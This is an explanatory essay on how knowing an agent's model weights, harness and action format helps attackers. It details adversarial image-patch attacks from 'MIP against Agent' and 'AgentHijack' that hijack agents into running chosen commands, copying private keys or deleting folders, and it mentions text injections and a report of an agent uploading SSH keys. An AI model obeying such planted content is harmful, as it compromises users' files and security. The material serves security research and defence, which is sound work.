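# Open-source availability and the security of deployed LLM agents: what attackers gain from knowing the model and the action format

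## What an attacker can know about a deployed agent

A large language model (LLM) agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The actions may be clicks on a web page, terminal commands or calls to another company's service. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, 24 of which came out or gained their main agentic features in 2024 or 2025.

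Agents read a lot of content written by strangers, which exposes them to prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or image, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Some injections require no knowledge of the target, but others work only if the attacker knows which model the agent runs and the exact format it must use for its actions. Open-source releases make much of this information public, so it matters how much it helps attackers and whether developers can protect their agents by hiding or changing these details.

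### One request, step by step

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, is a good example because its code is public and one of its engineers has described how it works. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a user who asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README.

The model receives much more than the sentence the user typed. The harness, which is the code around the model, first assembles a request with three main parts. The first is a set of instructions written for the particular model and bundled with the program. The second is a list of tool definitions, each with a name, a description and parameters; the shell tool, for example, takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The third is a series of messages covering the folders Codex may write to, when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the developer or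 user, the current directory and, last, the user's sentence. OpenAI's server adds its own system message and arranges everything into a single prompt.

The model's first useful output is a tool call that names the shell tool and gives a command to print the README. The harness runs the command, appends the printed text to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model produces an ordinary message to the user instead of another call.

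Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, a study of attacks on agents that work from screenshots, write such a system as A = (M, P, T). M is the model, P the action parser (the code that turns correctly written actions into real ones), and T the rule by which the environment changes when an action runs. One step of the loop is then

yₜ = M(Iₜ, b, hₜ),  aₜ = P(yₜ),  Eₜ₊₁ = T(Eₜ, aₜ)

where Iₜ is the current screenshot, b the user's task, hₜ the history so far, yₜ the model's output, aₜ the action and Eₜ the state of the computer. Codex needs no screenshot for the README job, since the history already contains the text it has to work on. In its first step y is the tool call, a is the command that prints the file, and E stays as it was, because printing a file alters nothing on the disk. E changes a few steps later, when Codex writes the diagram.

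P determines which of the model's outputs have consequences. A well-formed call to delete a folder may delete it, while a paragraph about deleting the folder has no effect on it. An agent's action scheme is the set of actions it may take, together with the exact text format in which the model must write them. Codex's harness is open, but part of this process is not public. The harness receives each tool call as a structured item, so the conversion from the model's raw output evidently takes place on OpenAI's server.

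### Six things to know, and three labels

An attacker may know any of the following about an agent, or none of them.

- The model family, such as GPT, Claude or Qwen. Each family has its own chat template, the special markers that separate system, user and assistant messages. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, describe an attack called ChatInject that imitates this structure, so that planted text looks to the model like a privileged instruction.
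- The exact weights, meaning the model's trained parameters. With these an attacker can calculate how each small change to an input shifts the output, and can improve an attack by computation instead of by guesswork.
- The system prompt and other standing instructions.
- The tool definitions, which reveal what the agent is able to do at all.
- The action scheme. It overlaps with the tool definitions but goes further, down to the field names and punctuation that the parser accepts.
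- The defences: filters, permission requests, sandboxes. Ji and colleagues argue that a defence often rests on a few core mechanisms and gives way once an attacker understands them. They built three attacks on such knowledge, one of which multiplied the success rate against certain defences by up to four.

An attacker can know a part of an agent without controlling it. The attacker in AgentHijack has the weights of the target model and uses them to train an image, but controls only one region of a web page. The attacker cannot change the weights, the system prompt, the parser or the user's request.

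An attacker who lacks documentation can also learn about an agent by observing it. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent's logs, actions and replies help an outsider reconstruct its design. Attackers can also use them as feedback. For example, someone who has slipped a document into a database and can see how often users retrieve it can keep rewriting it until they retrieve it more.

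The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's knowledge, usually labelled white-box, grey-box or black-box. A white-box attacker knows all six items in the list above. A black-box attacker knows none of them, and can only place content where the agent will read it and perhaps watch what follows. Grey-box covers everything in between, so the label is rather uninformative, because it includes attackers who would have to work in quite different ways. For example, someone who attacks Codex can read the harness, prompts and tool definitions but doesn't have the model's weights, while someone who attacks a firm's in-house agent may have downloaded the same open-weight model the firm uses but know nothing about the agent's tools.

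Ji and colleagues assume a black-box adversary who does not know the agent's architecture or model in advance, reasoning that real attackers have limited resources and limited knowledge of the target. This seems only partly right for products in 2026. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so an attacker who has to guess the model family has very few to choose from. For a growing number of agents, the attacker does not have to guess about the harness at all.

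### Open weights, open harness, published prompts

People call an agent "open" for at least three reasons. Its model may be open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run or study them. Its harness may be open source, so anyone can read how it assembles prompts and handles tool calls, whether or not the model is available. Or the maker may publish only some of the text and conventions around the model, such as system prompts or the protocol for connecting tools.

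The most common such protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a public standard for connecting agents to outside tools, which 20 of the 30 agents in the index support. MCP specifies how a harness and a tool server communicate, but each harness decides how to present the tools to its model, so an attacker can't learn that format from the protocol alone. Codex, for instance, lists a weather tool under a longer name that includes the server's name.

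At the end of 2025, most agents were still closed. Staufer and colleagues classed 23 of the 30 agents as fully closed and found an open framework or harness in the other seven: Alibaba's MobileAgent, Browser Use, ByteDance's Agent TARS, Google's Gemini CLI, n8n, OpenAI's Codex and WRITER. Two large developers have since opened coding harnesses. SpaceXAI announced in July 2026 that the published code of Grok Build shows how the agent assembles context, parses the model's responses and dispatches tool calls, and so includes P (*Grok Build is Now Open Source*, 2026). Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, presumed that the company wanted to regain its users' trust after one of them reported that the tool had uploaded private files, including SSH keys. In August, DeepSeek published the full source of its own harness as a developer preview.

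The table compares four coding agents. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* calls Codex CLI fully open-source, while Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page for Claude Code says all rights are reserved. Information about the DeepSeek harness's licence comes from noze's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026), and information about its support for other companies' models comes from i-SCOOP's *DeepSeek Harness turns every part of an agent runtime into a swappable plugin*.

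| Agent | Harness code | Prompts, tools and documentation | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Public | Public: instructions for each model and definitions of the built-in tools | Closed for the GPT models it normally uses; users can connect another service |
| Grok Build (SpaceXAI) | Public, Apache 2.0 licence | Public: code for the tools and for assembling context | Not in the release; users can connect a model on their own machine |
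| DeepSeek Harness (DeepSeek) | Public, MIT licence | Public: tool registry and agent loop, as replaceable plugins | Separate from the harness, which works with many providers' models |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Closed, all rights reserved | User documentation | Closed |

None of the three open harnesses includes a model. Someone who reads the code learns the parser P and most of the prompt, but not necessarily the model M, because a user can pair the same parser with either a closed model or one whose weights anyone can download. Other releases can be even narrower. SpaceXAI, whose code repositories still use the name xAI, has released the prompts of its Grok chat assistant, which reveal nothing about the model's weights.

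### A secret design and a secret key

Cryptographers faced the same problem long before computers. Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire*, published in a French military journal in 1883, set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. The third was that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. Kerckhoffs explained that by secrecy he meant that of the system's material part, such as its tables, code dictionaries and machines, and not that of the key. Too many people have to carry these materials, and the enemy may capture a copy in any battle. For that reason alone, he wanted the army to give up the code dictionary it was then using.

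The second requirement, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that designers should assume the enemy already has the design, though they need not publish it. Relying instead on attackers not knowing how a system works is called security through obscurity. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models a closed system as one that takes more effort to examine than an open one, which is a fair way to think of a closed agent too.

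A leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design. The few correspondents who share a key can agree on a new one the same day, but nobody can quickly change a design that every user of a system shares. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Gantmann and Akhawe remark that people who cite Kerckhoffs's principle often forget its requirement that the secret be easy to replace. Claude Code shows what happens when a secret doesn't meet that requirement. According to *Is Claude Code Open Source?*, a page by the software vendor Fast.io and not the strongest source, a file shipped by mistake on 31 March 2026 exposed about 512,000 lines of the agent's source code. Anthropic could correct the package, but anyone who had read the old one would still know how the agent works unless Anthropic built a substantially different agent.

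Being able to change a key is not enough either, because the key must also resist guessing for as long as it is in use. Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries defended breakable ciphers by arguing that an army could always change keys. He replied that this freedom was essential but deceptive, and that nobody should count on it through the accidents of a long campaign. Also, an enemy who has solved one message can immediately read every other message encrypted with the same key.

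The name of an agent's model is part of the agent's design and would make a poor secret. Three model families dominate, so an attacker can prepare an injection for each and put all three on the same page. Many products use the same model, so an attacker who discovers its name can use that knowledge against all of them. Switching models is also hard. OpenAI's guide advises developers whose prompt and tools suit another company's model to make significant changes before moving to a Codex model.

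An action scheme is a better candidate for a secret key than the model is. A developer can rename tools and rearrange fields without changing the weights, and the possible names are practically endless. Bolin notes that changing tools mid-conversation prevents the system from reusing earlier computation, so it would make sense to change the scheme between conversations. But every copy of a public harness ships with the same scheme, which makes the scheme part of the public design. It could become something like a key only if each installation or session generated its own.

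Even then, the analogy with a cipher is imperfect. In Kerckhoffs's essay, the correspondents keep the key to themselves and the enemy sees only ciphertext. An agent's model needs the current scheme in its prompt to act, and it reads the attacker's text in that same prompt. The attacker may not need to learn the key if they can induce the model to use it for them.

### Literal and described actions

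In some attacks, the attacker first chooses a string s* that the parser will convert into the harmful action P(s*), then adjusts an input until the model produces s*. Liu and colleagues do this by altering a patch of an image on a web page. They train the patch to bring the model's output closer to s* while keeping every pixel within a set distance of the original image. They target the string rather than the action because the parser is ordinary code that gradients cannot pass through. *MIP against Agent* (2025) describes altered screen regions that also make an agent call specific programming interfaces. The attacker needs the right action scheme and the weights of either the agent's model or one similar enough that the attack carries over.

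Other attacks describe a goal and leave the agent to write the action. Li and colleagues put posts on Reddit that told agents, in plain English, to go to a certain website and complete the user's request there. These instructions worked on commercial products whose inner workings the researchers said they did not know. When the Codex user asked for a diagram without knowing the action scheme, the model found the shell tool in its prompt and wrote the call, and an agent does the same for an attacker who describes a goal.

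Suppose a developer replaces the name of the shell tool with a random string in both the parser and the tool definitions. An image trained to make the model produce the old call now leads to text that the parser does not recognise, so the attack fails. The change does not affect a sentence that asks for the same result, because the model looks up the new name as it would for the user.

Either sort of attack can use images or text. A picture can contain a readable sentence that describes a goal, and Ji and colleagues mention methods that use a model's weights to refine text until it induces a specific tool call. Some attacks are mixed. ChatInject depends on the markers of a model family, so changing the model may defeat it, but changing the tool names need not, provided the planted message only describes what the attacker wants done.

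When an attacker describes a goal in words, a filter can inspect the text and the model may refuse to follow it, but a trained image patch contains no sentence for a text filter to find. An attacker who has the weights and knows the action format may therefore still prefer to train a patch that produces the exact action, even against an agent that would have obeyed a plain request.

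## Malicious image patches: an attack built from a public model and a public action list

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) trained patches of this kind in *Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches*. The altered pictures look normal to a person. When an agent captures one in a screenshot, its model stops doing the user's task and writes a short program that the researchers chose beforehand. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, published the study later in 2025 as *MIP against Agent* (MIP stands for malicious image patch), and the researchers revised it again in January 2026. They tested the patches under conditions increasingly different from those in training, so their results show fairly precisely which parts of an agent an attacker has to know.

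### An agent made of public parts

The target was the default agent in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft environment for testing agents that operate a whole Windows computer. The Arena's 154 tasks span 12 areas and include setting a timer and changing the font in a document. The agent has three components, and the researchers chose public versions of all three.

The first component is a screen parser, which finds the buttons, icons and text in a screenshot, draws numbered boxes around them and lists what each one is and where it is. It is separate from the action parser P, which works at the other end of the loop. The Arena recommends OmniParser for screen parsing and also offers a baseline that combines two other open-source programs, GroundingDINO and Tesseract.

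The annotated screenshot then goes to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The researchers used Llama 3.2 Vision, an open-weight series from Meta. It comes in two sizes, with 11 and 90 billion parameters, and each is available pre-trained or further trained to follow instructions.

The model writes its actions as Python code inside a marked block, and the harness extracts the code and runs it. The code can call 14 action functions that move the mouse, press keys, copy and paste, open programs and switch between windows. The default system prompt, which *MIP against Agent* reprints in full, explains most of these functions and gives worked examples.

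An attacker therefore starts with this agent's weights, standing instructions, tool definitions and action scheme. They don't know what the user will ask for, what else will be on the screen, what the agent will have recorded in earlier steps, or whether the developer has replaced one of the components.

### Fitting the pixels to a target text

In simplified form, the researchers' search for a picture that makes the model produce the target text s* is

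δ* = arg min L(M(I + δ, x), s*),  where |δᵢ| ≤ 25 inside the patch and δᵢ = 0 everywhere else

Here I is the screenshot with its numbered boxes, x is all the text given to the model with it, and δ is the small changes to the pixels' colour values. L is the loss, which measures how improbable s* is under the model, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of a word). Minimising the loss finds the changes that make s* the model's most likely output. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the limit on δ keeps any value from changing by more than about a tenth of that range. For a desktop wallpaper, the researchers also faded the changes towards the corners of the patch, which lowered the average limit to about 3.

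This search needs the weights. The wallpaper patch measures 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, so it has three million colour values, far too many to adjust by trial and error. An attacker with the weights can work backwards through the model's calculation to compute the gradient, which gives, for every colour value at once, the direction in which a small change would make s* more probable. Projected gradient descent moves the values slightly in those directions, pulls back any that have passed the limit, rounds them to whole numbers and repeats until the model gives every token of s* a probability above 99%. An attacker who could only read a closed model's replies could not compute the gradient.

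Gradients can't pass through the screen parser, so the researchers ran it beforehand, trained the patch on the annotated screenshot and chose a region where the parser had drawn no boxes. They checked periodically whether the patch had caused the parser to draw a box, and it never did. The agent also shrinks each screenshot to fit its model, so the researchers approximated this step during training so that the patch would still work afterward.

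The action parser P does not appear in the formula and matters only when the attacker writes s*. P must accept that text, so the function names, their arguments and the markers around the code must all be correct. If the attacker misspelt a function name, the patch could still make the agent output s*, but the output would have no effect.

The study used two target programs. The shorter one (33 tokens) opens a terminal and runs a command meant to overflow the computer's memory. The longer one (52 tokens) opens a pornographic website, which the researchers note could get an employee fired. Both programs end with the marker that Llama models use to close a message, so the target text depends on both the model's chat template and the action scheme. Both omit the screen description, plan and one-word decision that the default prompt requires before any code.

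### Removing the attacker's knowledge, one part at a time

The researchers placed their patches in a desktop wallpaper or in the image of a post on the social network Bluesky. In both cases the patch covered about one-seventh of the screen. They trained the patches on up to 12 user requests and 12 screenshots per setting and kept 12 others of each for testing.

An attempt counted as a success only if the model's output matched s* exactly. This test can miss working attacks, because an output with an extra code comment would fail even though it might still run. It can also overcount them, because it checks only the text and not whether the program ran. Liu and colleagues later tracked the changes that hijacked outputs made on the computer.

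The scores also depend on the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, while at temperature 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities. Ranges in the table cover the different programs, settings or models tested.

| What differed from training | What the patch was trained on | Score at temperature 0 | Score at temperature 1 |
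|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One request, one screen | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Request | One request, one screen | 0.57–1.00 | 0.31–0.66 |
| Screen | One request, one screen | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Request and screen | 12 requests, 12 screens | 1.00 | 0.75–0.90 |
| Request, screen and screen parser | 12 requests, 12 screens | 0.40–0.98 | 0.24–0.71 |
| Request, screen and earlier steps | 12 requests, 12 screens | 0.42–0.67 | 0.38–0.45 |
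| Request and screen | 12 requests, 12 screens, three models | 1.00 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Request, screen and model | 12 requests, 12 screens, three models | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A patch trained on a single screen took 600 to 3,000 training steps, and it often worked on user requests it had not been trained on. But it never worked on another screen, even though the new screens differed only in the positions of the desktop icons or the other posts in the feed. An attacker cannot know these details in advance, so these patches would not work in a real attack.

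Training on many screens solved this problem. The researchers used all 144 combinations of request and screenshot, eight at a time, for 20,000 to 28,000 steps. The resulting "universal" patches scored 1.00 at temperature 0 on requests and screens not used in training. Scores dropped at temperature 1, as expected, because a small chance of error at each token adds up. If a model gave each correct token a probability of exactly 99%, it would write the 33-token program correctly about 72% of the time and the 52-token program about 59%, and the universal patches did better than that.

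The researchers then replaced OmniParser with the baseline screen parser, which changed both the boxes on the screenshot and the written list of elements. The scores fell, but in no obvious pattern. The website program scored 0.98 in the social media feed and 0.40 on the desktop, while the memory program scored about 0.6 in both. Each figure comes from a single patch, so it is hard to tell whether the setting made the difference or some patches were just better than others.

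In another test, the agent started from an empty desktop and had to open a browser and go to Bluesky before it could see the patch. By then its prompt contained a record of its earlier actions, which was absent from the prompts used to train the patch. At temperature 0, the patches still worked about half the time on new screens. The agent needed a low temperature to do its job, even though this might help the attacker. At temperature 1, it failed to reach the website in four out of five runs.

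In the last test, the researchers trained one patch on three of the four Llama models, which took about 74,000 steps, and tried it on all four. It scored above 0.9 on the three training models but 0.00 at every temperature on the fourth, the pre-trained model with 90 billion parameters. The patch had worked on the instruction-following version of the same size and on the smaller pre-trained version, so a close relationship between models was evidently not enough for it to transfer. Having the patch on the screen slightly raised the probability of s* under the fourth model, but not nearly enough for the model to output it.

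This result rests on one patch with one target program in one setting. The fourth model is also an odd choice for an agent, because developers normally want a model that has learnt to follow instructions. Training the patch without one of the two instruction-following models, then testing it on that model, would have been more informative. Still, the failure agrees with earlier work by Schaeffer and colleagues and by Rando and colleagues, which the study cites. *MIRAGE* (2026), another study of inconspicuous image attacks, also describes transfer to unknown models as inherently limited. However, *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports some success with models that were not used in training.

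The attacker could therefore do without the user's request and the exact screen with almost no loss of effectiveness, and without the screen parser with some loss, but they needed the model. The first version of the study required "the same or highly similar" models "for optimal effectiveness". The stricter revised version requires the agent to use one of the models on which the attacker trained the patch. This fits the evidence better.

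### Why the patch contains the whole program

The researchers could have trained a patch that only persuades the agent to visit a website or open a terminal and leaves it to write the code. They call this an indirect attack and say it often adds points of failure in practice. For example, the patch may gain control of the agent, but the agent may then fail to write a working program. The program's length and difficulty matter much less if the patch contains the whole text, because the model only has to reproduce it.

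This reason has probably become weaker. Llama 3.2 dates from 2024, and most of the patches targeted its 11-billion-parameter version. Once persuaded to open a website, a stronger model would rarely have trouble writing the five lines of code to do it. But a more capable model might be harder to persuade, and a direct attack doesn't require the model to understand or accept a harmful goal.

The drawback is that the attacker must commit to an action format when training the patch. Unlike a plain-language injection, a patch posted on a social network no longer matches the agent's format if the developer later renames a function the patch relies on.

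A fixed text also suits some actions better than others. Han and colleagues point out that the number an agent gives to a button or link can change when the page layout changes, so a patch trained to make the agent click on element 21 may make it click on something else. The two programs in *MIP against Agent* avoid this problem because they do not use the numbers that the screen parser assigns. They open applications by name and type on the keyboard, and their only mouse movement goes to a fixed position near the top of the screen.

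The study did not test a changed action scheme. It varied the request, the screen, the screen parser, the preceding steps and the model, but kept the same 14 functions and code format throughout. The screen parser test is not a substitute, because replacing the parser changes only what the model reads, while renaming the functions would also change which outputs are valid. If a patch still worked after the functions were renamed, the model would presumably write the old names and the harness would reject them. The new prompt might also weaken the patch, or the model might correct some of the names itself. The study's scores are not enough to determine which of these would happen.

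Renaming the functions might not protect this agent. By default, the Arena lets the model run free-form Python and provides the 14 functions as a convenience. An attacker could therefore write s* in ordinary Python, whose names the developer doesn't control. Changing the action scheme could help only if the developer first restricted the harness to the listed functions.

The default prompt also tells the model to take at most one action per step, but the harness does not enforce this limit, so an attacker who controls the model's output can ignore it. The prompt's own examples put as many as four function calls in one block, and the target programs contain three and five. If the harness allowed only one call per step, the patch would have to stay on the screen and take effect again at each step, which the study did not attempt.

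### One success in a million

A patch works only when the right agent sees it, but the researchers argue that this offers little reassurance. If agents become as popular as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, an attack that succeeds once in a million cases would still compromise hundreds of computers.

The arithmetic is correct, but the rate of one in a million combines several conditions. Suppose that 300 million people use agents and that one agent in 50,000 comes across the patch, for a total of 6,000 agents. If a tenth of them run a model on which the attacker trained the patch, and it works on half of those, the attacker gets 300 computers. Showing the patch to more people can make up for a low chance of any one agent seeing it, but if none of the agents that see it run a model it was trained on, the attacker gets nothing, however many users there are.

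The comparison with chatbots is therefore of limited help, because the most popular chatbots run on closed models, as do most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed at the end of 2025. Lukas Aichberger acknowledged in Scientific American's *The New Frontier of AI Hacking* that attackers "have to have access to the language model that is used inside the agent". The study's success rates apply to people who run open-weight agents, who may number far fewer than hundreds of millions.

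An attacker who targets open-weight agents still has to choose which models to attack. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), a later paper on attacking computer-use agents, lists Qwen, Kimi, GLM and EvoCUA as models that developers are likely to build on, but does not list Llama. Aichberger and his colleagues write that an attacker can train one patch on several commonly used open models. However, the patch they demonstrated works on three models from a single series, which is much easier to achieve than a patch that works on models from different companies.

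Variety among open models makes the attack more work but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker could train a separate patch for each popular model and post them all. An organised group could afford this, since the researchers ran all their experiments on one machine with eight data-centre graphics processors.

An attacker may also have a particular victim in mind. Aichberger and colleagues describe a firm whose marketing department uses an agent to publish on several social networks. The agent's screenshots include posts by strangers. If the attacker knows which open model the firm uses, the one-in-a-million figure is irrelevant. Success then depends on whether the agent sees the attacker's post and how often a universal patch works on an agent already partway through a task. When the researchers tested that situation, their two patches succeeded 42% and 67% of the time on new screens at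 temperature 0. This kind of targeted attack seems a more convincing reason for concern than the number of chatbot users.

The most alarming possibility is a computer worm, in which a patch would make an agent share the post containing it, and other agents that saw the post would share it in turn. The revised study describes this mechanism as, to the researchers' knowledge, the first demonstration of a worm for such agents. That claim is too strong, because neither target program shares a post and the researchers leave a systematic study to future work. Such a worm would also stop spreading at any agent that used a model the patch was not trained on.

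Some practical obstacles are also untested. The researchers assume that no desktop icon covers the patch and that the malicious post is the first in the feed. According to Scientific American, the patch works anywhere in the frame and the hidden command survives compression. The published experiments support neither claim, because the patch always occupied the same place and *MIP against Agent* mentions recompression only as a possible defence. Social networks commonly recompress uploaded images, so an attack on them could depend on whether the command survives. No attacks outside experiments were known when the Scientific American article appeared.

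### Verifiers, blurred images and retraining

The study proposes several defences but tests none of them. One is a verifier, a separate module that reads only the user's request and the agent's next action and decides whether they fit together. The verifier never sees the screenshot, so the patch cannot influence it directly. It should catch a direct attack relatively easily, because the harmful program appears in plain text. For example, it could flag an agent that is about to open a terminal when the user asked for a timer. An attacker could respond with a program that looks plausible for many requests, such as one that opens a web page. The study also proposes that the agent itself compare its next action with the request and the current state of the task.

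Another defence is for the agent to crop, blur, recompress or randomly alter each screenshot, which might destroy the fine pattern the patch depends on. The researchers warn that this would also make small text and icons harder for the agent to read. An attacker who knew about the blur could also include it in the training, as the researchers did with the shrinking of the screenshot. Detecting images altered by an attacker is not easy either. The study cites Carlini and Wagner, who got past ten detection methods.

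*Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) tested three such defences against its own image attack, Chameleon, on two agents and two websites. An external model that checked each action against the user's instruction helped moderately, but it slowed the agent down and made it less useful. Random noise in uploaded images could stop the attack, but it made the pictures visibly worse. A line added to the system prompt telling the agent to ignore malicious content helped little, as one would expect if the patch acts directly on the model's calculation and is never processed as an instruction.

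Adel Bibi, another of the researchers, told Scientific American that developers could make their models more robust by retraining them on strong patches. For open models, this would help only users who install the new version, and attackers could download that version and train new patches against it. Alasdair Paren argued in the same article that many companies want security through obscurity, and that outsiders struggle to find weaknesses in systems they can't examine. That is a fair objection to treating closed models as safe, but the study contains no successful attack on one.

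The researchers advise people to avoid such agents, or run them only in a virtual machine that holds no sensitive data, until better protection exists. This advice applies even when attackers know the model and the action scheme. If a patch succeeds, the agent may still run the program, but there will be no private files to send.

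## AgentHijack: how many hijacked outputs become executed actions

Aichberger and colleagues checked only the model's output. In *AgentHijack*, published in September 2026, Liu and colleagues tested the same kind of attack and also checked whether the computer changed as the attacker intended. They put trained image patches on web pages and ran agents on those pages. They report that the model produced the attacker's text in 84.5% of cases, but the intended change happened in only 20.3%. An earlier, unrelated benchmark by Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), also called AgentHijack, tests how well agents cope with common disturbances rather than attacks.

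### Fifteen goals and five agents

The researchers chose 15 attack goals, five each against the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the user's data. The goals included copying a private key, overwriting a deployment script and deleting a project folder. The patches appeared on two web pages the researchers controlled, one imitating an article on CSDN, a Chinese site for developers, and the other a GitHub project page. The user asked for one of four harmless jobs, such as recording which version of Python was installed. This gave 15 × 2 × 4 = 120 cases for each of five agents, or 600 in all.

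Aguvis-7B, EvoCUA-8B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B are open models built to operate graphical interfaces. Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B are general-purpose open-weight models, which the researchers connected to the computer through a local wrapper. They trained each patch on the same model they would later attack with it, using the same kind of pixel search as before. The goal was to make the model output a command in the format the agent's parser required.

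That format was easy to find. *EvoCUA* (2026), for example, publishes a table of its agent's actions, all of which go through one function called computer_use. A left click requires screen coordinates, typing requires a text string, and pressing keys requires a list of keys.

The design favoured the attacker in some ways. All four harmless jobs required the agent to open a terminal, which was also the first step of the attack. The confidentiality goals were also fairly modest, because the agent only had to copy the secret to another folder or file on the same computer, not send it to the attacker.

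*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025) set a harder test, in which written injections told agents to send files out through a chat service, a shared drive or a forum. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted this in at least half of the cases on each platform, but succeeded in 27% of cases on the chat service and in none on the shared drive or the forum.

### Text, action and outcome

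Liu and colleagues report three rates, which correspond to y, a and E in their description of an agent:

- The text rate is the share of cases in which the model's output contains the whole target string.
- The action rate is the share in which the parser turns the output into the intended actions, such as opening a terminal and issuing the command.
- The end-to-end rate is the share in which the final state of the virtual machine passes a check, for example that the copied key exists.

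The table gives the number of cases out of 120 for each agent.

| Agent | Target text | Intended action | Intended change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 107 (89.2%) | 80 (66.7%) | 67 (55.8%) |
| Aguvis-7B | 100 (83.3%) | 60 (50.0%) | 30 (25.0%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85 (70.8%) | 52 (43.3%) | 17 (14.2%) |
| EvoCUA-8B | 95 (79.2%) | 60 (50.0%) | 8 (6.7%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 120 (100.0%) | 30 (25.0%) | 0 (0.0%) |
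| All 600 cases | 507 (84.5%) | 282 (47.0%) | 122 (20.3%) |

If every case that reached a later stage had also passed the earlier ones, the overall result breaks down as

0.845 × 0.556 × 0.433 ≈ 0.203

So about 56% of the text hits became the intended action, and about 43% of those actions had the intended effect.

The end-to-end success rate varies widely between agents. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 successes, and the rate for the other four agents together is 11.5%. The parser probably doesn't explain the difference between the two Qwen models, because both ran through the same type of wrapper. The larger model may have been harder to hijack, or the researchers may have found better patches for the smaller one.

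### Offline hits and online actions

The parser may not fully explain the drop from 84.5% to 47.0%, because the two figures may not describe the same outputs. *AgentHijack* presents all three rates as online results, meaning that they come from agents working on the test pages, and its formulas average over online cases. But its failure analysis suggests that not all of the rates are online results. Liu and colleagues write that in cases where the intended action never formed, the patch had produced the target string in offline validation, but the online output was something else, such as a click at a single point.

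The model must have written something different online, because a click is not a misspelt version of the target command. If the 507 text hits include such cases, the text rate comes at least partly from offline tests. The drop to 47.0% would then also include patches that worked on a saved image but failed on a live page, where rendering, cropping, compression and small layout changes altered the model's input. The UI-TARS results fit this reading, since the model produced the target text in every case but the researchers describe it as easy to trigger on a single frame and unstable in a running task.

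The action rate also depends on more than whether the output is in the right format. The parser would carry out a well-formed click on the wrong button, but the case would still count as a failure because the attacker wanted a terminal command. The drop of 37.5 percentage points is therefore best taken as an upper limit on how much the parser's strictness reduced the attacker's success rate. The true figure could be much smaller, and the study doesn't report enough detail to calculate it.

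### Format errors and failed execution

Liu and colleagues describe each agent's typical failure but do not count how often each cause occurred. Format was the main problem for Aguvis, which often produced ordinary explanations, malformed fragments or incomplete commands where the parser needed a terminal action. This is the study's best evidence that a strict parser can stop some attempts even when the attacker knows the format and has trained the patch for it.

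Most of the other failures had little to do with format. The Qwen models sometimes returned to the user's job, and UI-TARS clicked in the wrong places or repeated actions. The researchers say EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page instead of acting, but this explanation doesn't fit its results very well. An agent that doesn't act should fail before it forms the intended action, yet EvoCUA formed that action in 60 attempts and failed afterwards in 52 of them.

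Across all five agents, 160 of the 282 intended actions did not produce the intended change. The causes included typing into the wrong window, doing things in the wrong order, sending an incomplete command and lacking the necessary privileges. EvoCUA's action table helps explain the first two. Opening a terminal from the keyboard and typing a command are separate actions, and the typed text goes to whichever window is active. If the terminal is slow to open, the command may end up in the browser. An agent like Codex, whose shell tool takes the command directly, would avoid this problem, so an attacker who got it to make a valid tool call would probably fail less often.

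When an attack did work, the user might not notice. In one run, the agent opened a terminal as soon as it saw the page, copied the target file into the attacker's folder, and then went back to the user's task. A developer who checked only whether agents finished their tasks would miss the attack.

### Resistance or incompetence

UI-TARS's end-to-end rate of zero may reflect the agent's poor computer skills rather than resistance to the attack. Liao and colleagues left the same version of UI-TARS out of their tests because it struggled with basic tasks such as opening files and navigating to web pages. Liu and colleagues recorded whether agents completed the user's harmless task, but this doesn't establish whether an agent could have carried out the attacker's actions if asked directly.

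*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by pairing each attack with a harmless task that requires the same interaction. For example, if a malicious page tries to make the agent download a file, the paired task removes the malicious content and asks the agent directly to click the download button. A failed attack counts as a defence only if the agent completes the paired task. Otherwise, the paper attributes the failure to a lack of ability and excludes it from the attack success rate. This correction might raise AgentHijack's end-to-end rates for the weaker agents, because the same number of successes would be divided by fewer cases.

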